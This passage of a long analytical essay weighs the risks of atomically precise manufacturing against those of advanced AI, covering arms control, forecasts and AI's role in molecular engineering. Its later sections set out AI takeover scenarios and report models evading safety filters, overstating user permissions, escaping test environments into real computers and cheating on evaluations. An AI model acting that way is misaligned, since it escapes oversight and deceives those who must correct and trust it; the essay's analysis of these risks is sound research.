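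For arms control, APM looks more like biology than nuclear physics. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and making that much usually takes a large plant that inspectors can look for. A nanofactory would not need such a plant, and it might get its carbon from the air. But the first nanofactory would probably take many specialists years to build, so until it exists, APM would be about as hard to hide as a nuclear programme. Afterwards, a small stolen machine could start a new arsenal, as a stolen microbial culture can. Governments would therefore have a much better chance of reaching a useful agreement before the first factory works.

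Banning the technology would be difficult because it has so many peaceful uses. Jacobstein argues that it resembles chemical technology more than chemical weapons. He also warns that a nearly perfect ban could leave the technology to the few who ignored it. If 10,000 laboratories could do the work, for example, a ban that stopped 99.99% of them would leave one. That laboratory would be a greater danger than a single holdout with most other weapons, because it could multiply its weapons within days.

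To preserve peaceful uses, a treaty on APM could permit nanofactories but forbid certain products, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries make toxic chemicals for permitted purposes but forbids using them as weapons. But a government could obey such a treaty for years and then produce an arsenal in a few weeks. Limiting the number of factories would help far less than limiting nuclear warheads, where a thousandfold cut would remove nearly all of a country's ability to destroy. If nanofactory capacity doubles every three days, a country allowed only a kilogram of factories needs just 30 days longer to build up than a country allowed a tonne.

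### Watchers who watch each other

A world authority with inspectors everywhere could itself become oppressive. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann look for ways to reduce the danger without creating such an authority. They expect today's weapons monitoring would miss work on APM weapons. Satellites can detect much of what matters in a nuclear programme, but inspectors looking for dangerous nanotechnology would have to check small laboratories down to the level of molecules. Peterson and her colleagues think this would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state.

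They argue that ordinary surveillance from above invites abuse, and that letting citizens watch officials would limit the abuse but destroy everyone's privacy. They prefer an automatic network that reveals information to people only when it detects something everyone has agreed in advance should raise an alarm. The US National Security Agency once tried a version of this in a programme called Thinthread, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections. Thinthread showed that such a network was technically conceivable, but its replacement showed how easily a government could remove the safeguards.

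Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that present surveillance misses a great deal. The illegal drug trade moves large quantities of goods and money despite decades of policing, and people building secret weapons laboratories could use the same channels. Peterson and colleagues suggest that legalising drugs might weaken those channels, though they call the idea controversial.

They think defending against an attack is much more achievable than preventing one. Their version of the active shield is a network of machines that monitor each other and act against any that malfunction. Engineers would publish the designs, and all countries would switch the system on together, so nobody would have to trust a single institution. This would require extremely secure software. Their best example is seL4, a small operating-system core that programmers have mathematically proved secure, given certain assumptions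 about the hardware.

The plan does not depend on a superintelligence, but it has a serious weakness. The country that is ready first might attack instead of waiting for the others, which would bring back the crisis instability that Gubrud described. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that they see no simple answer to it.

### Would anyone see it coming?

Most safeguards would take years to set up, so the amount of warning matters. In 2014 and 2015, Open Philanthropy spoke to five specialists, who thought close observers would very likely notice dangerous APM approaching unless someone developed it in secret. Drexler said people who knew what to look for would see researchers building stiffer structures and machines with more moving parts long before the technology was mature. Marblestone thought governments could watch for threats and regulate them as they appeared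 if the technology developed gradually and openly.

The specialists disagreed about whether APM could be developed in secret. Phoenix told GiveWell that a government could perhaps do it in as few as ten years without giving any warning. It would not need famous scientists, whose sudden silence people might notice, and it could design products in advance, ready for the first working factory. Marblestone replied, in effect, that people would notice the missing chemicals, money and researchers' time. He also expected secrecy to slow the work, because early progress in a field often depends on lucky discoveries such as DNA origami.

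Marblestone and Drexler both thought a secret project was unlikely in the climate of the time. One of Marblestone's reasons was that APM was not a known priority of any government. That is a good reason only while the technology looks remote. If experiments began to suggest that a nanofactory was within reach, governments would have more reason to start secret projects just when those projects would be most dangerous.

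The Ottawa project gives some idea of what outsiders would notice. In 2014 Phoenix estimated that the world spent about $1 million a year on APM, assuming there was no secret project. Five years later, the Canadian government publicly announced its support for the $220 million Ottawa project. But the company behind it published so little that titotal's 2023 review still found the field largely stalled, and few outsiders could have known how well the project was going. Future observers may likewise know who is trying to build a nanofactory but not how close they are.

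Even ten years' warning might not be enough. Diplomats took about twelve years to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its members took 26 years after it came into force to destroy their declared stockpiles. Governments might reach an agreement on APM faster if they were frightened enough, but they would have to begin when the first signs appeared.

Phoenix eventually reversed his earlier position and concluded that open development would be safer. Hobbyists and academics would improve cheap tools step by step, as volunteers did with RepRap, a 3D printer designed to make its own plastic parts. Society would have time to adjust, and no country would be likely to gain a large lead. Open development conflicts with the Foresight Guidelines, which would restrict development tools to approved users. It reduces the danger of a surprise attack by a government but makes the tools easier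 for terrorists to get. Phoenix was unsure, and suggested that a funder first pay experts to judge whether the technology was too dangerous to develop this way.

### Which dangers remain

Safeguards that don't need advanced AI work much better against some threats than others. These judgements are rough, because nobody has been able to test the safeguards on a nanofactory.

| Danger | Best safeguard without advanced AI | Likely protection |
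|---|---|---|
| Accidental runaway replicator | Fixed factories, outside control and artificial "vitamins" | Very good |
| Weapons made in household factories | Mechanical limits on what they can make | Good for a narrow range of products |
| Terrorists with an unrestricted factory | Few such factories, under heavy guard | Fairly good until one escapes |
| Arms race between governments | Joint development, with inspection agreed early | Uncertain, and poor once rivals have factories |
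| Secret state project | Watching money, materials and researchers | Uncertain |
| Deliberately released replicator | Prohibition and control of the means to build one | Poor once someone has built one |

AI would not fill every gap in this list. In an arms race, governments mainly lack a reason to trust each other, and AI would not give them one if each side had its own. Joint factories and the threat of retaliation might keep the peace, as deterrence has helped to do between nuclear powers since 1945. But nuclear powers have never had to fear falling behind by a factor of five within a week, so their record is only modest evidence. It still suggests that people might live for a long time with a danger they have not removed. Someone who calls that "safe" will find AI less necessary than someone who wants the risk close to zero.

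The case for needing AI is strongest for a replicator that someone releases on purpose. Freitas and Merkle argue that defences against harmful organisms have mechanical counterparts that should work equally well or better. But the existing defences did not stop COVID-19 from killing millions of people, so matching them might not be enough. Human engineers would probably need decades to design and install a worldwide defence against unfamiliar replicators. Until then, everyone would depend on governments to keep unrestricted factories away from people who would misuse them, and to refrain from building such a replicator themselves.

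## Which is likely to arrive first, advanced AI or atomically precise manufacturing?

Advanced AI will very probably arrive before atomically precise manufacturing (APM). People who argued in 1999 for hurrying AI assumed that APM would otherwise arrive first, perhaps within a few years. Most of the dates forecast for APM since then have passed without a nanofactory, while AI has advanced much further. Most of the remaining chance of APM before 2040 depends on AI helping to build it, so the worry that APM will arrive first is not a good reason to hurry AI.

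### The race as it looked in 1999

In March 1999 Yudkowsky told an online mailing list that he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and possibly as early as 2003. His most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. A critic on the list, den Otter (1999), included these figures in a reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. In July Yudkowsky put the arrival of nanotechnology at 2015, superhuman AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. Den Otter answered that if nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky thought, five years was ample time to wipe out civilisation.

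Yudkowsky's own dates had nanotechnology arriving before AI, so he wanted to bring AI forward by at least a decade. In his plan he set 2010 as the target, with 2005 preferable, and wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020. His signs that nanotechnology was close included coverage in *Time* and *Business Week* and IBM's initials spelled out in xenon atoms. In 2000 his new Singularity Institute guessed that its AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, according to a passage quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*.

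Nobody has built a nanofactory or fought a war with one, and no AI redesigned itself into a superintelligence by 2020. But AI has come much closer to what was forecast than atomically precise manufacturing has. AI systems now write software, solve research problems in mathematics and do part of the work of developing their successors, while the largest structure that the Ottawa team has built by mechanosynthesis contains 18 carbon atoms.

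The 30% figure is harder to evaluate because it covered the whole period until a superhuman mind existed. But anyone who expected a war by 2015 should have become less worried about nanotechnology when that year passed with no sign of the weapons.

### Four decades of forecasts

Drexler mostly avoided giving dates. In a 1993 prediction archived by Elon University, he wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", including a million supercomputers in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 probably matched only a handful of the best supercomputers of 1993. In 1994, according to the Foresight Institute, he advised people counting on the benefits of nanotechnology to plan on 20 years, and those who feared a competitor would get it first to plan on 10. These were safety margins, so scoring them as best guesses would be unfair.

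Phoenix (2002) made a bolder forecast in *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*. He began by saying that nobody could give a sensible timeline, but concluded that an assembler might take less than ten years (2012), would likely take fifteen (2017) and would almost certainly exist within thirty. Scientists had just made a polio virus from scratch, and he also expected someone to build a bacterium from scratch within four years. Craig Venter's team took eight years to make a synthetic bacterial genome work, and they had to put it into an existing cell.

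Other forecasters were also too early. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that advanced nanotechnology would most likely appear in 2025. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future*, which describes much more conventional research, forecast that the field would expand into molecular nanosystems after 2015–2020. James Lewis of the Foresight Institute, reviewing such forecasts, wondered whether APM always seems to be about 20 years away.

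Several forecasts were conditional, however. Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that dangerous APM might be possible within a decade if funders invested heavily and researchers agreed on a route. Neither condition was met, so the passing of 2025 does not refute their forecast. Phoenix had also told GiveWell in 2014 that he thought a modest, well-designed project would have a reasonable chance of building objects a cubic micron in size within five years.

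In 2002 Phoenix imagined a company that would spend $100 million and finish an assembler in under three years, once other people had solved the basic chemistry and robotics. The Ottawa project is the closest thing to a test of this scenario. It had a larger budget, but seven years after the government announced its support, the team can only attach carbon atoms two at a time. Phoenix could fairly answer that the project lacked the groundwork he had assumed, but the result suggests that money was not the only obstacle.

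Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress towards APM had stalled because researchers could not agree on whether it was feasible or how to reach it. Jones thought the science was simply hard, though he also estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. Both could be right, but commercial incentives are also weak, because the first steps towards APM have few uses that anyone would pay for. Snodin guessed in 2022 that the world spent between $10 million and $100 million a year on work well aimed at APM. AI companies can sell each new model, and the industry now spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

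The economist Robin Hanson has the best forecasting record so far. In *My Critique of Drexler*, Hanson (2013) guessed that people had come 10% to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, full nanotechnology would take 90 to 270 years in total, with 63 to 243 remaining. Hanson's own estimate was one to three centuries.

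Drexler replied that Hanson was extrapolating from the label "nanotechnology". He said most of the money under that label had gone to materials science, while molecular scientists had gone from building atomically precise structures of a few hundred atoms to building ones of many millions. His point about funding is fair, but the large structures assemble themselves from soft molecules such as DNA, and nobody has yet used them to build anything stiff.

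| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999: war with nanotechnology before 2015 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: self-improving AI becomes superhuman around 2020 | Too early |
| Phoenix, 2002: assembler likely by 2017, almost certain by 2032 | First date missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005: advanced nanotechnology around 2025 | Missed |
| Hanson, 2013: one to three centuries to go | Consistent so far |

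Thirteen years is far too short to confirm a forecast of centuries, and Hanson was extrapolating from work done by people. One of his readers commented at the time that the estimate seemed accurate for human minds but that sophisticated machine intelligence could make progress much faster. A Foresight Institute post from around 2009 also got the order right, at least as things look now. Its writer guessed that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that.

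### Snodin's estimate and how to update it

Snodin made the most explicit estimate of whether APM will come before or after AI. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He multiplied three guesses: a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that someone develops it between the arrival of that AI and 2040.

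0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.032

This gives about a 3% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 with the help of transformative AI. He added a 1% to 2% chance that it arrives by then without such AI coming first, for a total of 4% to 5%. So even in 2022, roughly two-thirds of the probability came from scenarios in which transformative AI helps.

The 16% now looks much too low. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in late 2025, AI experts gave on average about a 32% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 50%. AI has advanced quickly since both forecasts, so 80% is also worth trying.

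A higher chance of transformative AI also makes APM less likely to arrive without it. Snodin made his estimate of 1% to 2% when he thought there was an 84% chance of no transformative AI by 2040. If that chance falls to 50%, his estimate should shrink roughly in proportion, to between 0.6% and 1.2%.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | Nanotechnology by 2040 after such AI | Nanotechnology by 2040 without it | Share that runs through AI |
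|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (Snodin) | 3.2% | 1–2% | 62–76% |
| 32% (expert survey) | 6.4% | 0.8–1.6% | 80–89% |
| 50% (Cotra) | 10% | 0.6–1.2% | 89–94% |
| 80% | 16% | 0.2–0.5% | 97–99% |

The totals are less reliable than the shares. Snodin's 50% covers any nanotechnology about as powerful as APM. Replacing it with 15%, the middle of his range for a nanofactory of Drexler's type, lowers the chance by 2040 based on Cotra's figure from 10% to 3%. The 40% is also a guess, and it should be higher if transformative AI comes early, because there would be more years to build things before 2040.

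One critic thought Snodin's figure for progress without AI was far too high and put it below one in 10,000. He argued that even a huge project would need several breakthroughs in a row within about three generations of graduate students. The Ottawa results suggest a higher chance. The team works with scanning probe microscopes, and Snodin had named such work as perhaps the most likely source of surprisingly fast progress. But even if the results tripled the chance of APM without transformative AI, cases with transformative AI would still account for about three-quarters or more of the total chance, using Cotra's figure.

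### What AI does for molecular engineering now

Drexler's original route to APM began with proteins. When he wrote *Engines of Creation*, the best programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some biochemists had little hope of designing new ones soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020. Protein design then advanced quickly. In 2023, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, which gradually refines a random cloud of positions into a plausible protein backbone. Other software then chooses the amino acids. When the laboratory made designs meant to bind to five chosen targets, 19% worked, whereas older methods often needed thousands of attempts per target.

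Making a protein that changes other molecules is harder than making one that sticks to them. In 2025 the same laboratory reported new enzymes that break ester bonds. The reaction takes several steps, so the team used a neural network to check that the working part of each enzyme would hold its shape at every step. X-ray structures of some of the enzymes matched the designs to within 0.1 nanometres.

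An arm in a nanofactory would need about that accuracy, but the comparison is misleading because X-rays of a crystal show only the average positions of its atoms. They do not show how far a protein, which is soft, bends when it pushes a reactive molecule against a surface. Baker's group has also designed proteins that fit together as an axle and a ring, but the axle turns at random because nothing drives it.

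AI has also made it much faster to calculate the forces between atoms. The standard quantum method becomes so slow for large structures that chemists usually limit it to a few hundred atoms. In 2025 Meta and its academic partners released OMol25, a collection of more than 100 million such calculations that took about six billion hours of processor time. A neural network trained on data like this can give similar answers about 10,000 times faster, so a week's calculation takes a minute. A designer could use it to test thousands of tool tips before making one.

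These learned models still make errors that matter for APM. In 2025 Bowen Deng and colleagues found that three widely used models underestimated the forces on atoms far from their usual resting positions, because the training data came mostly from structures with atoms near those positions. Drexler's error rates depend strongly on stiffness. For his typical part, a model that underestimated stiffness by 15% would overestimate the chance of straying too far by a factor of about 3,000. Deng's team found that a little extra training could correct much of the problem, but users have to know that their model needs it.

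Some outcomes in mechanosynthesis are also too close to predict by calculation. In the Ottawa team's attempts on bare silicon, the calculated bond energies of carbon to the tool and to the surface differed by only 0.03 electronvolts. Chemists usually call a calculation accurate if it comes within about 0.04 electronvolts. A network that reproduced the standard method perfectly would have the same uncertainty, so only the experiment could show whether the carbon would end up on the tool or the surface.

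AI can run some of the experiments, as the Oak Ridge system did when it nudged molecules across copper. In 2024, a group at the National University of Singapore reported that it had trained neural networks on the judgement of expert chemists to select where a microscope should alter the bonds inside a single molecule. Similar software could analyse the Ottawa team's images, select a fresh tool molecule after each reaction and keep working overnight. But even if the work went ten times faster, demonstrating the minimal assembler's error rate would still take about a century, down from about a thousand years.

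Self-running laboratories have made larger gains with liquids. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University let chemicals flow continuously through a reactor and measured them as they reacted, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. This gave the controlling AI at least ten times as much data. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The experiments tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Laboratories like these could help researchers find better protein machines, but they do not position molecules one at a time.

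*Universal Fabricators*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), explains that researchers can now design proteins that never existed in nature, but cannot direct trillions of them to organise into a material large enough to hold. ARIA is spending £50 million on this problem and funds 11 teams that use proteins to assemble inorganic and composite materials. It has also asked for partners who can supply the specialist testing the teams need, which suggests that measurement, as well as design, limits their progress. The teams aim to make useful materials, and the programme's founding thesis, Jayapurna's *Universal Fabricator*, describes the goal as composites with a programmable structure. Success would be a step along Drexler's wet route, but still a long way from a machine that makes its own parts.

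| Step towards APM | What AI can do now | What still needs physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Protein parts | Propose shapes and amino acid sequences | Measure motion, strength and lifetime |
| New mechanosynthetic reactions | Rank thousands of candidate tools | Find which ones work and how often |
| Small structures | Recognise atoms in images and plan movements | Build them, then repeat enough times to measure errors |
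| Stiff moving machines | Simulate friction and vibration | Make the first one |
| A complete factory | Help design and control it | Run millions of devices together for long periods |

AI therefore saves work mainly by reducing the number of failed experiments. Suppose one in 50 candidate tools works and each takes two months to make and test. A team that tries them one after another would need about eight years on average to find a good one. If AI raised the success rate to one in five, the average would fall to ten months. But someone would still have to repeat the search for every new reaction, and the later steps would probably take longer to test.

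### Does anyone need AI to build it?

The claim that people cannot design APM without automated engineering goes back to *Engines of Creation*. According to the Foresight Institute post mentioned above, the book predicted that automated design systems, with or without human-level intelligence, would create nanosystems too complex for human designers. The post's writer thought this had come true so soon that people took it for granted. In the 1990s the writer had built a program that designed microprocessors from a description of the instructions they should execute. The program was part of a large AI project, but people were already starting to call such work design automation.

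Whether APM needs AI depends on what counts as AI. Nobody could specify every atom in a kilogram of carbon by hand, so APM certainly needs design software. But chip designers have used such software for decades, and it can do nothing outside its narrow task. There is only weak evidence that APM needs machines that can take over much of an engineer's thinking.

An engineer has to deal with the number of different parts, not the number of atoms. Drexler's robot arm has millions of atoms but only 49 parts, and human teams regularly design machines with many thousands. A full nanofactory would be much more complicated but would repeat the same few mechanisms an enormous number of times, as a computer chip repeats a small set of standard circuits.

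The history of protein design also counts against the stronger claim. In 1986 Drexler argued that engineers did not have to predict how natural proteins fold, because they could choose new ones that fold predictably. Baker's group confirmed this in 2003 by designing a protein of 93 amino acids with a shape unknown in nature, which folded almost exactly as planned. They used conventional software based on physics and statistics, 17 years before AlphaFold solved the prediction problem. AI later made protein design far quicker and more reliable, but people had already shown that they could do it without AI.

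In 2004, Freitas and Merkle thought engineers could begin designing whole systems with existing chemistry software. They wanted funders to ask for complete proposals, arguing that nobody would develop a Saturn V rocket by accident. They also warned that investors who expected results in three to five years would not pay for the work, and that systematic design was urgent if anyone wanted a working system within two decades. Those two decades have passed without a large public programme of that kind. Slow progress is some evidence that APM is hard, but little evidence that only AI could build it, because so few people have tried.

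On the other hand, APM may be too hard to develop without AI. Nobody knows how to get from soft molecular machines to stiff ones, and there may be too many possible intermediate designs for people to search. Scaling up is another problem, which Shvydun and colleagues call a huge barrier because building upwards from tiny parts adds many more places where something can fail. They expect AI to help interpret data, simulate structures and design systems. If a route exists but is very hard to find, AI might make it possible to build APM this century rather than never.

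People could probably have built APM without advanced AI if they had worked at it for long enough, but AI is advancing so quickly that it will probably arrive first. Anyone who tries to build a nanofactory in the 2030s will have powerful AI tools and will use them, so in practice it may not matter whether AI is strictly necessary to build one.

### Why the race is no reason to hurry

Yudkowsky's advice in 1999 made some sense given his forecast. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the total risk is about eight percentage points higher if APM arrives before AI. If AI were 90% likely to arrive second, speeding it up enough to ensure it arrived first would remove about seven points of risk. That reduction would justify accepting a good deal of extra danger from AI.

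If atomically precise manufacturing has only a 2% chance of arriving before advanced AI, ensuring that AI comes first would remove about 0.16 percentage points of risk. Hurrying AI would therefore make people less safe if it raised the risk from AI by 0.2 points. The benefit would probably be smaller than 0.16 points, since no amount of hurrying could guarantee that AI comes first.

Speeding up AI would also bring APM closer. Suppose researchers with transformative AI need eight years to build a nanofactory. If that AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2035, the nanofactory arrives in 2038 instead of 2043, and governments lose five years in which they could have agreed on inspections. If AI does much of the work of building APM, speeding up AI cannot add much time between the arrival of the two, whereas Yudkowsky in 1999 treated AI and nanotechnology as developing independently.

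The race could matter again if governments halted advanced AI development for many decades. Snodin's figures imply that, without transformative AI, the chance of developing advanced nanotechnology is roughly 0.1% a year between 2022 and 2040. A ten-year pause would therefore add about one percentage point to the chance that APM comes first. A fifty-year pause would add much more, because the yearly chance would probably rise as the technology matured, especially if existing AI tools kept improving.

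A sudden advance in mechanosynthesis could also make APM more likely to arrive first. Governments could then either speed up AI or slow down APM. Slowing APM would probably be easier, because only a handful of groups work on it directly and they need expensive microscopes, specialist chemists and years of funding.

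## Would relying on AI bring in a larger risk?

Relying on AI could well bring in a larger risk than the one it removes. Some of the people who know the strongest models best put the chance that AI will kill or overpower humanity at 10% or more, and there is little evidence that APM is that dangerous. But most of this risk comes from building advanced AI at all, which companies are doing for reasons unrelated to APM. Relying on AI to make APM safe would add more risk if it made developers hurry or led people to hand over more control.

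### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted to build almost any superhuman AI before nanotechnology arrived. In late 2002 he realised that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been fatal if it had worked. His 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* explains how he had missed this. He had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but assumed that if people survived long enough to build a superintelligence, it would be too smart to go wrong. Even after he saw that its makers would have to design it to be friendly, he did not really believe that they could fail.

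He also came to distrust his old argument that people should hurry because AI was the best option available. He now saw that even the best available project could kill everyone if its AI had a fatal flaw, however much worse the alternatives were. He decided he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe.

This rule makes sense only if waiting is fairly safe, so his new position depends partly on APM being less urgent than he thought in 1999.

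In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably not be the first to build one. Yudkowsky answered that the two were the same problem, except that making AI friendly means ruling out a large share of the possible designs. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, thought it could make sense to cut precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but that this reasoning goes wrong when people are biased in applying it.

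### A hostile AI with a nanofactory

Also in 2008, Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* described how a hostile AI could use APM. He imagined an AI that works out how to design proteins, orders the DNA for them by email, and pays someone to mix what arrives, or tricks them into it. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions and builds better machines, which build better ones in turn, until the AI has mature nanotechnology. He thought this might take about a week. The AI would then no longer need people, and it might kill them without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else.

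*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies less on this step. In its fictional example, an escaped AI acquires money and computers and releases an engineered virus long before it has advanced molecular machines. The book offers the story as one of many possibilities, much as a beginner can predict that a strong chess program will win without knowing which moves it will make.

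The more ambitious proposals for using AI to guard against APM would put an AI in charge of nanofactories or of a worldwide active shield. If that AI were misaligned, it would already have the machinery that the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario had to obtain by trickery.

### Could intelligence replace experiments?

Many people doubt the story of the week-long breakthrough. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot know the result of a measurement nobody has made unless it can calculate it from what is already known. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. No comparable data exist for mechanosynthesis, where the Ottawa team could not explain nearly half of its failures in placing carbon. AlphaFold also provides a partial test of the 2008 story. Six years after its success, nobody has used proteins to build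 anything like a nanofactory, though AlphaFold is a narrow tool and the AI in the story could also do the rest of the work.

A superintelligence would still need fewer experiments than people do. Suppose human researchers would need 300 rounds of experiments, each taking two weeks and depending on the one before, for a total of about eleven and a half years. An AI that learned enough from each round to need only 30, and used robots to finish each round in three days, would be done in three months. The sceptics are probably right that APM would take more than thought and a few parcels, but this does not show that it would take decades. Those who take the danger seriously often imagine a million superintelligences working for a year, and nobody can say with confidence what they would be unable to do.

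Their other reply is that a hostile AI could achieve its aims without APM. It could steal money, break into computers, and hire, bribe or threaten people to do physical tasks. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, lists hacking, politics, persuasion, drones, robots and new weapons among the advantages AI might have over people (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

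An AI that killed everyone early would have to survive without human industry. Power grids would fail within days or weeks, and today's robots depend on spare parts from all over the world. A few robots could perhaps run on solar panels, which can last 30 years, while they salvaged chips from houses and data centres. Rebuilding industry that way would be slow, but the AI would have no competition.

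A patient AI might instead keep people alive and working until it no longer needed them. Stalin took most of the 1920s to turn a senior post in the Communist Party into dictatorial power, using institutions that other people had built. If an AI had to take power this way, people would have more time to notice and stop it. APM is therefore not essential to an AI takeover, but it would remove one of the main reasons to expect a takeover to be slow.

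### How trustworthy are the strongest models?

AI companies report that their models behave well most of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says that the company judged a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, to pose very low alignment risk. Around September, Anthropic found that its newer Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and was somewhat more likely to believe unproven claims of permission. Internal monitoring also caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed.

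Rare failures would matter more if an AI controlled nanofactories. If it made a billion decisions a day and overstepped its limits in one out of a million, it would do so a thousand times a day. A better-behaved AI can still be more dangerous if it is also more capable, because it can do more damage on the few occasions when it misbehaves. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its earlier Mythos Preview model, the company called that model its best aligned so far but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

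Some failures have already affected systems outside the laboratory. According to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments three times and gained unauthorised access to real computers. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards, and setup errors contributed. Agents that OpenAI was testing also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano described this as cheating to get a good mark, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Wiblin's introduction to his lectures points out that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely.

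Christiano traces such behaviour to training, which rewards models for high scores and so produces models that pursue them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he predicts that training on human feedback will probably stop working at some point. He also expects people to find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, so they would have to rely on some AI systems to check others.

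Outside evaluators have been less satisfied than the companies. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that models automating research posed very little catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, though that does not mean the risk was high. METR also studied AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary of the results, reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and that monitoring systems caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios.

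Companies also make mistakes that could weaken their own checks. They often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training rewards the reasoning itself, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless regardless of what it does. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists such training among the lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, along with running agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring them.

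### Estimates of the danger

Current models could hardly overpower humanity, so these findings are only indirect evidence about a superintelligence. Estimates of that danger are personal judgements, and they refer to different events:

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% |
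| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if people build AI as fast as they can | Not stated | About 50% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |

Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment research. In Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he says that current models pose little risk, but that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, considers 10% a reasonable figure, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thinks AI could make cyberattacks and biological weapons worse, but sees no credible way for it to cause human extinction in the near term.

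In the takeover Christiano describes, AI systems would control the world, and people would be unable to stop them but might survive. Even if people survived, never regaining control would be an existential catastrophe. Hubinger's figure excludes cases in which people survive but permanently lose control, and anything that happens after ten years. Anyone who accepts either estimate should therefore set *a*, the risk from AI in the earlier comparison of the two orders, at 10% or more.

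The higher the risk from AI (*a*), the less it matters whether AI or APM comes first. If APM alone carries a 2% risk and an aligned AI would remove nine-tenths of it, developing AI first lowers the total risk by 1.6 percentage points when *a* is 10%, but by only 0.9 points when *a* is 50%. If *a* is 15%, safety work that cut it to 13% would lower the total risk by more than developing AI first would.

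The estimates are a much stronger argument against building AI just for protection. With the same assumptions, people who could choose never to build advanced AI would be safer without it unless *a* was below about 1.8%. If *a* were 15%, the risk from APM would have to exceed 16% before AI was worth building as a defence. Sceptics about APM and pessimists about AI would both reject building it on those terms.

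### Wei Dai's case against racing

One response to these numbers is that careful people should build a safe AI before careless people build a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pursued a version of this plan for years before giving it up because alignment proved too hard. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had argued with Yudkowsky about it since 2004, thinks that it would have been a bad plan even if alignment had been fairly easy. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, gives five reasons:

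- MIRI would have had to build its own untested philosophy of ethics into the AI.
- A small team could not be confident that it had found every hidden problem.
- Success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world.
- Most people would not have trusted that group if they had known about the plan.
- The plan inspired others to join the race and made it harder to win support for a pause.

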